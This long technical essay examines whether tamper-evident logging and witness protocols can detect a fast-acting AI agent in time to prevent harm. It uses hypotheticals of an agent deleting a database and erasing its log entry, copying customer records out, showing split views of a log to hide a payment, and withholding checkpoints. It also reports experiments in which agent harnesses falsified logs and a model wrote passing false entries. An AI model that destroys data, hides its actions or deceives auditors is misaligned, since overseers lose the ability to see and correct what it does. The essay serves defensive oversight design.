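# Whether after-the-fact tamper detection is enough against a fast-acting AI agent

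## Tamper-evident and tamper-proof designs, and the time limit on detection

In computer security, tamper detection means finding out after the event whether someone has altered a system or its records. Suppose a company gives an AI agent write access to a server. At two in the morning, the agent deletes the customer database and removes the record of the deletion from the server's log. Staff arrive at nine to find the database gone, and if the log is an ordinary file, they have no record of what happened. With a tamper-evident log, they can tell that someone edited it, but they learn this seven hours after the deletion, too late to prevent the loss.

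An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. For example, it may run commands, edit files or send requests to other machines. Write access is permission to create, change or delete data, and an agent generally needs some of it to do useful work on a server. A log is a running record with an entry for each event on a system, such as which account ran which command and when.

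A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from data of any length. The definition in ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) also requires that finding two different inputs with the same hash be computationally infeasible, so in practice altering a file changes its hash. A digital signature is data that a signer computes with a secret key and attaches to a message, so that the recipient can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. A hash alone is weak protection for a log, because an agent that can rewrite the log can also recompute the hash. The hash helps only if it is stored where the agent cannot write, or is signed with a key the agent does not hold.

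### Three kinds of design

The terms for these designs come mostly from hardware, where engineers have to assume that an attacker may pick up the device and drill into it. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) compares one family of designs to a bank vault, which slows a thief down, and another to a burglar alarm, which sets off a response. For an unattended device, that response often means erasing its secrets before the thief can read them. The third family only leaves a mark for an inspector to find, using materials such as paint that bleeds a second colour when scratched, tape that tears, and brittle cases that crack.

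In software, an alteration to a *tamper-evident* system leaves a trace that a later check will find. A *tamper-responding* system responds automatically when it detects tampering, for example by erasing keys or shutting down. A *tamper-proof* system is one that a stated class of attacker cannot alter.

The US government has built the first two into a purchasing standard, FIPS 140, which covers cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts with them). The current version, 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four security levels and takes its tamper requirements from the 2012 ISO/IEC standard. ISO/IEC has since replaced that edition with *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), which keeps the four levels. According to a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), Level 1 requires only production-grade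 components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque cover, and Level 3 adds tamper detection and response for covers and doors, with a strong enclosure or coating. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec, gives the same order. For Level 4, Weingart describes a circuit board wrapped in a mesh of fine conductive lines, with sensors for voltage, temperature and radiation, and a circuit that cuts power to the memory if anything disturbs them. That device passed at Level 4 under the first version of the standard.

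A device that only shows tampering ranks below one that reacts to it, because someone has to look for the signs. ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015) reprints the formal definitions: tamper evidence is an "observable indication" of an attempt on the module, tamper detection is an "automatic determination" of one, and tamper response is an "automatic action" that follows detection. Weingart says an organisation that uses tamper-evident devices must have an audit policy and follow it, because otherwise nobody will find the evidence. These grades are for cryptographic hardware and software and apply to an agent on a server only by analogy, but tamper evidence on a server also needs someone to check it.

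"Tamper-proof" makes sense only relative to a particular attacker. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, wrote that marketing departments like the word and that the engineers who build the devices regard it as "merely an aspiration". Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* (1996) describes a security module that banks used for VISA transactions. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next. This mattered little to the banks because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. The same weakness would be fatal in a pay-TV smartcard, which sits in the opponent's home for years. For an AI agent, the protection depends on what the agent's account can reach. A log on a drive that physically cannot overwrite old data is tamper-proof against an agent with full administrator rights on the server,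 but not against a person who can physically destroy the drive.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes tamper-proof systems that send each event to non-rewritable storage as it happens. The server has to wait for each write, which slows it down considerably under load, and the method needs special hardware that most cloud machines lack. Tamper-evident logs use software to attach cryptographic tags to the entries, and an auditor (a person or program that reads the log looking for wrongdoing) uses the tags to discover tampering afterwards. Avoiding the special hardware and much of the slowdown is a large part of why tamper-evident designs are attractive.

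### Protecting the record and preventing the act

A tamper-proof log does not make the server safe, though the name may suggest it does. In the opening example, the only difference would have been that the lines about the deletion were still there at nine o'clock. The agent would still have deleted the database, because permission to delete the database is separate from permission to edit the log.

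A system can also have tamper-proof data without a tamper-evident log. A company could keep its database on storage that blocks deletions and its log in an ordinary text file. The agent could then corrupt the log, making it hard for an auditor to work out what the agent had tried to do, but the customers' data would survive.

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who breaks in, gains administrator rights, and then edits the logs in memory and on disk to hide the break-in, which is close to what the agent does in the example. Their stated goal is for an auditor to be able to detect any such edit. They do not aim to stop the break-in or undo whatever the attacker does with its new rights.

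Staff can still use a trustworthy record to decide which account to shut off, which files to restore, and which other machines to check. But these steps reduce the harm only if there is something left to save when staff take them.

### The condition D + R < T

Three durations settle whether there is. The *detection time*, D, runs from the agent's first harmful or preparatory act until a responder knows of it. The *response time*, R, runs from that knowledge until the agent has stopped. The *damage time*, T, runs from the same first act until nobody can undo the harm any longer. Detection prevents permanent harm only if

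D + R < T.

The idea is older than AI agents. The security consultant Winn Schwartau wrote it as P > D + R, where P is the time a protective barrier holds, D is the time to detect an attack, and R is the time to respond. He illustrated it with a jewellery store robbery. The alarm goes off almost at once. The police take 20 seconds to analyse the call, another 20 to reach a patrol car, and between one and four minutes to drive there, so the robbers expect to have about two minutes. If the window is plain glass, P is zero, and the robbers can escape if they finish within the 121 seconds of D + R.

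Schwartau's P ends when the attacker gets through, whereas T ends when the harm becomes permanent, which can be much later. For the server, suppose the agent needs one minute to delete the database and nine more to delete the backups, so T is ten minutes. An alert reaches the engineer on call five minutes after the first deletion, and she needs fifteen more to log in, work out which account is responsible and revoke its access. D + R is therefore twenty minutes, and the data are lost. Now suppose the backup service keeps deleted backups for a day and the agent cannot shorten that period. T grows to just over a day, so with the same log, agent, and detection and response times, the engineer can save all the data.

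Tamper evidence affects only D. It can shorten D, or make it finite when the agent would otherwise have hidden its tracks. D ends only when a responder knows about the tampering, so a mismatch that sits unread in a monitoring system for six hours adds six hours to D. All three durations also vary from one incident to the next, so whether the condition holds is a matter of probability. A company whose average D + R is below its average T can still lose its data in an incident where D + R exceeds T.

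Automatic response shortens D and R, sometimes to a fraction of a second, but a quick enough attacker can still defeat a tamper-responding device. Weingart describes an attack with a shaped explosive charge, whose jet can penetrate a device at nearly 25,000 feet per second, fast enough to destroy the memory-erasing circuit before it acts. The attacker then has between a few seconds and a minute to restore power to the memory before its contents fade.

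### Harm that accumulates

The condition above has a cliff edge, which suits a deletion. Other harms build up steadily. If the agent copies customer records to an outside address, each record is beyond recall the moment it leaves, so in the strict sense T is close to zero and every detection comes too late. That would be a silly conclusion if most of the records are still on the server. For harm of this kind the better formula is

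loss = rate of harm × (D + R),

with the clock starting when the harm starts. Schwartau argued in 2000 for measuring risk in this way, as exposure time, meaning the time an intruder has to do damage without interference. At an invented rate of 1,000 records a minute, a D + R of twenty minutes costs 20,000 records. Waiting until nine o'clock for the staff to notice, and then fifteen minutes for them to act, costs 435,000. Every minute off either term saves another thousand, and detection that comes late is still worth having.

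The formula assumes that losses grow at a constant rate and that there is always more to lose. If the company has only 300,000 records, the agent finishes at seven in the morning, and finding out at nine does nothing to protect their confidentiality. If the agent speeds up, for instance by taking over more machines, it does more damage per minute as time passes, so the same delay in detection leads to much larger losses.

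### When the clock starts

D and T both start at the first harmful or preparatory act. An agent that means to delete a database may first have to look for a password, raise its own privileges, or find the backups. If one of these steps triggers an alert, D can end before any harm has happened.

*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on the design of secure buildings, gives the rule that the total delay from walls, doors and walking distance should equal the guards' response time, counting from the first point of detection. A thick wall gives the guards no extra time if the intruder gets through it before any sensor trips. In the terms used here, the response time R must be less than T − D, the time left after detection. Weingart made a similar argument for putting a tamper-evident layer over a stronger one. If breaking the device takes days, a regular audit may find the first scratches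 while the inner layer still holds.

The order of the agent's steps therefore matters. In the opening example, the agent deletes the data and then edits the log, so even an auditor continuously reading a perfect tamper-evident log could not detect the tampering until after the deletion. If the agent had disabled the log first, an alert auditor might have caught the tampering while the database was still intact. The log could also contain an accurate entry from when the agent raised its privileges, but someone would have to read that entry and recognise it as trouble before the agent took its next step.

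### Whether evidence is enough

People who think evidence suffices argue that prevention is weak because every barrier has an unknown number of gaps. IT World Canada quoted Schwartau as saying that because "we do not know the value of protection" we cannot trust it completely anywhere. A company can, however, measure its detection and response times by running a drill. Schneier (2003), in *The Speed of Security*, came to a similar view from the pace of new vulnerabilities, and concluded that products cannot provide security without trained people watching them around the clock. On this view, the sensible course is to assume that some bad actions will get through, make sure no one can hide them, and keep good backups so that T is long. Tamper-evident logs are cheap enough to put everywhere, and most damage to data can be repaired if a clean copy exists. I find this convincing for many ordinary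 systems.

The opposing view is that a fast agent finishes before anyone can respond. Schneier also noted that worms spread worldwide in minutes. An agent likewise issues commands at machine speed, while R still includes the time a person needs to wake up, read something and decide. For a harm that can't be undone, such as a leaked secret or a payment the bank cannot recall, T may be seconds, and a more reliable log does not lengthen it. Some argue further that an agent able to improve itself would outrun any audit. Weingart adds in a footnote that if the data lose their value quickly, or the audits are too far apart, the attacker may make no effort to cover the evidence. An agent that can finish before anyone looks has no need to edit the log, so a tamper-evident log would then contain the same accurate record of the irreversible harm as an ordinary one.

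## What a tamper-evident log can and cannot prove

A tamper-evident log can prove that its entries have not changed since some earlier moment, but not that they were true or complete at that moment. This follows from how these logs work, and most of them start from a hash chain.

### A hash chain over four entries

Suppose the agent in the opening example leaves four entries in the server's log:

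1. 02:00:01, agent opens a file of passwords
2. 02:00:04, agent logs in as database administrator
3. 02:00:09, agent deletes the customer database
4. 02:00:12, agent closes its connection

The logging program stores a hash beside each entry. It computes h1 from entry 1 alone, and each later hash from the entry together with the hash before it:

h2 = H(entry 2, h1), h3 = H(entry 3, h2), h4 = H(entry 4, h3),

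where H is the hash function. It also sends a copy of h4 to another machine, where the agent cannot write. To check the log, an auditor repeats each calculation from the stored entries and hashes, and then compares the stored h4 with the outside copy.

Now the agent changes entry 3 to "agent reads the customer database". Which check fails depends on how much else it rewrites.

| What the agent rewrites | Entries 1 and 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Outside copy of h4 |
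|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 | pass | fails | passes | matches |
| Entry 3 and h3 | pass | passes | fails | matches |
| Entry 3, h3 and h4 | pass | passes | passes | does not match |

Correcting h3 only moves the mismatch along to entry 4, because the logging program computed h4 from the old h3. An agent that can write to the whole file will carry on to the end, and then the log is consistent from top to bottom. Only the copy on the other machine exposes the change. With a signature on it, that copy is a *checkpoint*, and the chain is worth little without one. (How often outside parties collect checkpoints is a matter for the next section.)

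### Proving that a log has only grown

A chain is slow to check. To get from an old checkpoint to the present, the auditor has to recompute the hash of every entry in between. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs, and so on up to a single hash called the root. Write a, b, c and d for the hashes of the four entries. Then

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d), root = H(ab, cd).

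To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs about twenty hashes.

The same tree can prove that nobody has changed the log's earlier entries. For example, an auditor may have kept the root of a three-entry log, H(ab, c). The server now presents a four-entry log with the root H(ab, cd), and sends ab, c and d as proof. The auditor rebuilds the old root from ab and c, and the new root from ab, c and d. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged, since a server with different entries would have had to find two inputs with the same hash. Crosby and Wallach developed proofs of this kind for logs in 2009. Their length also grows only with the logarithm of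 the number of entries, so an auditor can confirm, without reading a huge log, that entries have only been added to it.

*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) uses tree proofs as receipts. A device such as a smart lock or a factory machine sends the hash and time of each log entry to a trusted "log notary", which builds one tree per period, such as an hour, and publishes the root. Another machine that has dealt with the device can request a receipt from the notary. If someone later wipes the device, the receipt still proves that the entry existed. The notary needs about 8 KB per device per hour, however many entries arrive, and can locate an alteration to within a second.

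### Keys that the logger erases

Even with checkpoints, an agent that takes over the server can rewrite every entry made since the last checkpoint, and its hash. In the late 1990s, Bellare and Yee, and separately Schneier and Kelsey, addressed this by having the logger replace its secret key after each entry and erase the old one.

The keys are for a *message authentication code*, a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The auditor puts a first key, K1, on the server and keeps a copy. The logger uses K1 to tag entry 1, derives K2 from K1 using a function that can't be reversed, and overwrites K1. It tags entry 2 with K2, and so on. If the agent gains administrator rights just after entry 3, it finds K4 in memory. It can use K4 to tag any later entry, but to alter entry 3 without detection it would need K3, which no longer exists on the server. This protection of earlier entries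 is called *forward integrity*. The auditor can regenerate every key from K1 and check every tag.

An intruder can also cheat by cutting off the end of the log. Zhao and colleagues point out that KennyLoggings, an earlier design, stores each tag in readable form beside its entry. An intruder can delete everything after entry 2 and hand over a shorter log whose tags are all still valid. Their own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag over all the entries so far and encrypts any copy it saves, so an intruder has no valid tag for a shorter log.

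Forward integrity protects only the entries written before a break-in. Once an attacker fully controls the machine, nothing guarantees that new entries are true, a limit that *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) takes from Schneier and Kelsey. If a company gives its agent full administrator rights on the first day, the agent can read the current key from the start, so there is no earlier period for forward integrity to protect.

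### The tamper window

Erasing keys protects an entry only after the logger has tagged it, and ordinary audit systems leave a gap before that point. They record *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system's core (the kernel) to open files, start programs or send data. Auditd, the standard Linux tool, puts each record in a queue in memory and writes it to disk later. The *tamper window* is the time from an event until nobody can alter its record unnoticed. An intruder who gains administrator rights inside that window can edit the queue, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration in which an attack did so in time. The window can be short. eAudit, a faster research system, moves records out of the kernel at least eight times a second, but a prepared script can still do a lot in the eighth of a second or so that a record waits.

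Nitro computes the tag inside the kernel as the system call happens, then immediately replaces the key. By the time the intruder has administrator rights, the keys used to tag the break-in are gone. The design assumes that the intruder cannot read the kernel's secrets before that moment and that there is time for one quick calculation. Each processor core has its own key and tag, so cores do not wait for a shared one. Nitro runs on eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small, checked programs into the kernel, so it can be installed without rebuilding the kernel.

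After tagging, the entry can stay in memory for up to 200 milliseconds in one buffer and then up to a second in the next. An intruder can still destroy it there or, later, on disk. The auditor will learn that entries are missing but may never learn what they contained. In the condition D + R < T, this log can shorten D and still leave R long, because the responders know only that someone tampered with the server and must work out the rest.

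Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores, recording 68 kinds of system call and running each experiment 30 times. The seven stress tests included a simulated mail server and compiling the Linux kernel. Everyday workloads included a web browser, a web server and file compression. They measured overhead as the processor time that logging added, relative to the time the workload took without it. QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, had an overhead of 15.9% to 895.1%, and some machines crashed. They report that Nitro improved on existing systems by 10 to 25 times under stress and 2 to 10 times on everyday work. In the stress tests, QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of its log entries, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%.

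If the server drops even one entry after tagging it, the auditor's recomputed tag will not match, just as if someone had deleted the entry. An overloaded server could therefore set off a false tampering alarm.

Another test replayed two known attacks 20 times each and altered the logs. Nitro exposed every alteration and recovered the untouched entries. One of the evaluation's stated questions was how quickly Nitro would respond, but the paper gives no time between the tampering and its discovery. That time depends mostly on when the logs reach a trusted machine and when somebody checks them there, and Nitro does not control either.

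### What tamper-proof loggers add and cost

Tamper-proof loggers go further by storing records where an intruder on the server cannot change them. HardLog and OmniLog send records to a separate circuit board with storage that the server cannot rewrite. NoDrop keeps the log on the server and uses an Intel processor feature to isolate the memory that holds it.

Zhao and colleagues introduce HardLog as a synchronous system, one that stores each event as it occurs. They later describe it more narrowly, as synchronous for "predefined critical system calls", and when they consider combining their tags with hardware like HardLog's, they allow for "some bounded delay" before an entry reaches the board. On that account, HardLog fully prevents tampering before storage only for the calls on its list and leaves a short window for the rest. The record of an agent's harmful act gets full protection only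 if the act uses a listed call, and many harmful acts consist of ordinary file writes and network connections.

| System | Window for unnoticed alteration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | About an eighth of a second | Loses up to 4.9% of entries under stress |
| Nitro | None after the tag, which the kernel computes during the call | Loses up to 2.2% under stress; overhead similar to eAudit's or lower |
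| HardLog | None for listed critical calls; a bounded delay for others | A separate board |
| OmniLog | None; covers more calls than HardLog | A separate board; slower than NoDrop |
| NoDrop | None | Needs an Intel processor; over ten times Nitro's overhead on average; loses no entries |

The comparison with NoDrop comes from Nitro's developers, who ran both on the same Intel machine. NoDrop has more overhead, but its log survives the attack, which Nitro does not guarantee. The two are nearly equal in timing, since both commit the record almost immediately after the event and neither alerts anyone to read it.

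### An intact record of a disaster

The original four entries all pass the integrity checks, even though entry 3 records a disaster. The auditor's software compares hashes without interpreting the entries, so somebody still has to read them.

Reading a log and hashing it catch different problems. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models from three vendors the records of coding agents at work. The models identified the software fault the agent had been dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in 17% or less when they had only the finished code. But they were bad at detecting altered records. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. A majority vote of three human readers caught 37% of the altered copies. A hash chain with an outside checkpoint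 would have caught all of these later edits, but it would not have identified any of the software faults.

A log's layout can make it faster to read. The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, stores each agent action under eight headings, including what the model proposed, which safety rules the software applied, whether a person approved, and what changed. In one test on artificial data, a search of these fields for safety-rule decisions returned only relevant entries, while only about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant. Faster searches shorten D if someone is searching the log.

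### Events that never reached the log

All of these checks work on entries that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that protecting the entries, however well, cannot show that none are missing. Its example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends.

In the model used here, the agent and the team that runs it write their own log. They may leave out actions but never invent them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway under another team's control, accurately records whatever passes through it. An auditor applies a rule to the records to classify the firm's claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

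Two different versions of March can produce the same agent log. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In the second, it also sends c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The firm's claim is true in the first version and false in the second, but a rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

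Adding signatures, a hash chain and outside checkpoints of the agent's entries cannot help the auditor choose between the two versions. The agent never wrote an entry for c, so these additions are identical in both. A record that differs between the versions would help, such as the gateway's list of delivered mail.

Yue Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the agent's log is signed, passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's record shows four. The auditor cannot be sure that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. Still, the gateway's record reveals a discrepancy that the auditor could not have found from the log alone, and it identifies which email to investigate.

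The firm's claim is much easier to disprove than to prove, because one authenticated email with no matching approval in a complete list of approvals disproves it, while supporting it takes evidence about every email the firm sent. The proofs give only necessary conditions, and even an independent record is not enough if the agent can send mail without going through the gateway. The model also generously assumes that the agent never invents entries. Without that assumption, the signed log is still inadequate, and an auditor can no longer take the agent's own entry as proof that something happened.

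A signed log can meet its specification without being complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. The problem arises when a company offers a valid signature as evidence that nothing else happened.

### The 28 falsified records

To show that this happens in practice, Yue Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment from the preprint *Hearsay*. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log outside that software flagged all 28. *Hearsay* confirms these numbers, but the test is narrower than the summary by Zhao and colleagues suggests.

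The code that runs an agent, called its *harness*, passes messages between the model and the tools and usually writes the log as well. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of one harness, a coding tool called aider, and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

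The score of 0 of 28 was certain in advance, because the harness hashes whatever it writes and a false entry therefore gets a valid hash. The result demonstrates in working software the argument about missing entries, but it is not an estimate of how often hash chains fail. The test that scored 28 of 28 was also easy, because the experimenters knew what they had falsified.

In later, more informative tests of the outside log, the experimenters compared it with the harness's record in both directions. They treated anything found only in the outside log as an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication or a rewrite. On 84 runs with a model from another vendor, with the rules fixed before the first run, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records as containing a fabrication. In an earlier set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations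 but flagged 37 of 115 clean records, until the experimenters extended the list of harmless differences to ignore.

They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to write a false entry that would pass. All 65 attempts using new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the relevant rule checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A one-line fix, which lets each genuine sentence count only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

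Logs can also omit events when no one is trying to deceive anyone. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Unmodified SWE-agent left such gaps in 19 of 28 runs, and each log looked complete.

### Where the recorder must sit

A recorder has to sit outside the agent and its harness, at points that every relevant action must pass through. Dai and colleagues used two such points. On the connection to the model, a proxy (a relay that all the traffic goes through) copied every request and reply. At the operating system level, a separate process recorded each program that started and each file that changed.

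The proxy log and the operating-system record are both necessary. In one test, the harness changed a failing software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The proxy recorded the false result because that was what the harness sent. The operating-system record contained the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Some information is missing from both records. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the outside log has only its exit code and not its text.

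The recorder also needs protection from the agent. In the runs with rules fixed in advance, the harness had no permission to write to the outside log and no network route except through the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The operator could still rewrite the outside log, but for those runs the model's vendor held its own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the proxy's byte for byte. An operator that runs its own model would have no vendor's copy to compare against.

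For other harms, other systems are well placed to record the action, such as a bank's payment system for payments or a mail gateway for email. These systems could also refuse the action, which is a form of prevention covered in a later section.

Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three of the frameworks kept an append-only log but wrote it themselves, and the other 13 kept no such log.

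### Proposed log formats for agents

The Agent Flight Recorder, one of several proposals to standardise what agents record, combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and publishes a Merkle root on a public blockchain after each batch of events. It adds about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. Until a batch closes, an agent that takes over the machine can rewrite the events in it. Publishing after every event would close most of that gap but would cost about $230 per 100,000 events at the same fee.

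*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, proposes a hash-chained log format. One field names the component that wrote the record, and if it is empty, readers are to assume that the agent wrote the record itself. AIMS, a separate IETF draft on agent identity, requires tamper-evident audit records. Yue Zhao and colleagues note that the minimum fields in AIMS include the requested action but leave out details such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still not show where the customer records went.

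Sharif's draft is the more useful of the two on timing. It requires high-risk systems to write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database write or a message. In the opening example, the deletion would be logged before the database was gone. However, the writer of the record declares whether it came before or after the action, and a hash chain doesn't check whether that label was true when written. An outside timestamp, which the draft leaves optional, would show the latest time the record could have been written. The early entry shortens D only if a person or program reads it before the agent acts, which may leave a few milliseconds for a single database command.

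## How often witnesses and auditors check

A log entry is useful only after two delays. The first lasts until a checkpoint that covers the entry reaches a machine outside the agent's control, which ends the tamper window. The second lasts until an auditor reads the entry. The detection time D runs until then, unless someone notices the harm itself sooner. Witnesses shorten only the first delay.

### Why one log operator is not enough

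Suppose a bank carries out a payment order from a company's AI agent only if the order comes with a proof that it is in the company's log. The agent has taken over the log server, including the key that signs the checkpoints. In what engineers call a *split view*, it shows the bank a log containing an order to send €50,000 to a stranger and shows the company's auditor a log without that order. Both versions carry valid signatures, and each only grows from one checkpoint to the next, so neither the bank nor the auditor can find a fault in its copy.

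The bank and the auditor would expose the trick if they compared the root hashes of their two Merkle trees. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) relies on that comparison to catch a dishonest log. It specifies public logs of website certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates, and site owners can search the logs for ones they never requested. But a log's readers have to contact each other to compare roots, and a bank has no routine reason to send hashes to its customers' auditors.

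A witness makes the comparison unnecessary. It countersigns a checkpoint only after verifying that entries have been added to the log but none changed or removed. If the bank and the auditor both require the same witness's signature, the agent has to choose one version of the log, because a witness that has signed a log containing the order will refuse to sign a version that omits it.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several current witnesses follow, sets out the exchange:

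1. The log sends its new checkpoint, which contains the log's name, the number of entries, the root hash and the log's signature. With it go the size of the last checkpoint this witness signed and a proof that the new tree extends the old one.
2. The witness checks the signature against the key it holds for that log.
3. It compares the stated old size with its own record. If they differ, it rejects the request and replies with the size it has.
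4. It checks the proof. If the log has not grown, the two root hashes must be identical.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and returns its own signature, which includes the time.

The messages are small. In the specification's example, a log grows from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163, and the proof consists of four hashes. The witness must save its new record before it replies, and it must handle one request at a time. Otherwise its record could revert to an earlier size, and the log could then get the witness to sign a different continuation from that point.

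A witness in this protocol receives only hashes, so it cannot check what the entries record. Its first signature on a log also doesn't show whether earlier entries were altered, because it has no earlier checkpoint to compare with. A company that brings in a witness after an incident therefore gets no assurance about entries made before the witness started.

### How many signatures a reader needs

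One witness can fail or collude with the log's operator, so readers usually accept a checkpoint only if some minimum number of witnesses has signed it. If that minimum is too low, a split view is possible again. Suppose there are ten witnesses and the bank accepts any three signatures. The agent can show three witnesses the log with the payment order and the other seven the log without it. An auditor who asks for seven signatures then gets seven genuine ones on the log that omits the payment order.

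agwa, a commenter on Hacker News, gave the remedy for this case, which is that the auditor needs eight signatures. In general, if the bank requires *a* signatures and the auditor requires *b* out of *n* witnesses, the two sets must share at least *a* + *b* − *n* members. With three and eight out of ten, they share at least one, and an honest witness signs only one history. If as many as *f* witnesses might collude with the log, the overlap has to be larger than *f*:

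a + b − n > f.

If two witnesses collude and the bank still asks for three signatures, the auditor would need signatures from all ten witnesses. If the bank and the auditor each ask for seven, they share at least four witnesses, which is enough. But an outage of four witnesses would then stop everyone, including the bank.

A public blockchain, like the one the Agent Flight Recorder uses, can replace a list of witnesses because every reader sees the same root for each batch. If a second root appears for the same batch, readers in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design keep the earlier one and treat the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. Readers still need to get a copy of the entries elsewhere, since the blockchain holds only the hash.

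### When a checkpoint is missing or old

Withholding new checkpoints from the auditor is simpler for the agent than forging a second history. Yesterday's checkpoint has genuine signatures from every witness but contains nothing about today's payment. agwa found this gap in a monitoring program that never checked whether a checkpoint was recent. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires that a log be unable to show auditors a different or older view than other readers see, but the mechanism for auditors is still under discussion.

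The timestamps partly close the gap. A witness will not sign a tree smaller than the last one it signed, so the agent cannot get the same witness to put a new date on an earlier, smaller checkpoint. A signature dated five minutes ago therefore shows that this witness had seen no later version at that time. An auditor who rejects anything older than, say, ten minutes will notice within ten minutes that the log has stopped supplying newly signed checkpoints.

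The auditor has to track the time since the last checkpoint, because the witness does not. Under the protocol, the log contacts the witness, and the witness is not required to investigate if that contact stops. A missing checkpoint alone has to trigger an alarm in the auditor's software; otherwise, the agent can extend D indefinitely by cutting one network connection.

For this to work, the log must produce checkpoints even when nothing has happened. AWS CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' accounts on Amazon's cloud platform, delivers a signed summary called a digest every hour, even if there was no activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, so deleting one leaves a visible break.

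Missing digests can also have innocent causes. AWS lists a misconfigured storage policy and disruptions to its own service. When AWS redelivers the missing files out of order, the chain can look broken for a while. Staff who have seen a few such gaps may stop worrying about them, and an agent with permission to edit the storage policy could deliberately create a gap that looks the same.

An agent might also turn off recording. CloudTrail then delivers a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the stop command. If someone turns recording back on, a new chain of digests begins with no link to the old one. An auditor who verifies only the links within each chain would find two valid chains with an unexplained gap between them.

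### Intervals in current systems

Certificate Transparency has the longest public record of using such intervals. When a certification authority submits a certificate, the log immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*. Laurie designed it this way so that nobody has to wait for the log before using a certificate. A browser can accept the certificate as soon as the log issues the promise, but an auditor may not find it in the log until the merge delay ends.

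Logs used to be allowed a long merge delay, such as the 24 hours that Chromium's *Recognized Logs* gives for Google's Argon2024 log. Since April 2025, Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* has also admitted logs of a newer design, whose merge delay may not exceed one minute, although the cryptographic idea is the same. In the discussion under DeBlasio's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025), Luke Valenta pointed out that the design encourages no delay at all, because the log's reply includes the entry's position in the tree.

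| System | What the interval measures | Longest planned wait |
|---|---|---|
| Older certificate log (Argon2024) | From the promise to the entry's place in the tree | 24 hours |
| Newer certificate logs | The same | 1 minute |
| AWS CloudTrail | From one signed digest to the next | 1 hour |
| Log notary of Koisser and Sadeghi | From one published root to the next | 1 hour in their example |
| Agent Flight Recorder | From one published root to the next | No time limit; 100 events in the cost estimate |

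The Agent Flight Recorder counts events, while the others count time. An agent that performs one action a second fills a batch of 100 in under two minutes. But if it performs 60 actions, the last of them harmful, and then stops, the batch stays open until something else happens. A recorder could avoid this by closing the batch after 100 events or one minute, whichever comes first.

Public witnesses could sign every few minutes or more often, since each signature takes one short exchange, but they are new. As of April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and staging (a rehearsal before real use) and was still preparing one for production. It ran the existing witnesses on a best-effort basis, and a failure of the staging witness did not page an engineer. The name of one list of logs it serves suggests a capacity of ten requests a second for 4,000 logs. If that is right and the logs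 share the capacity evenly, each could get a signature about every seven minutes.

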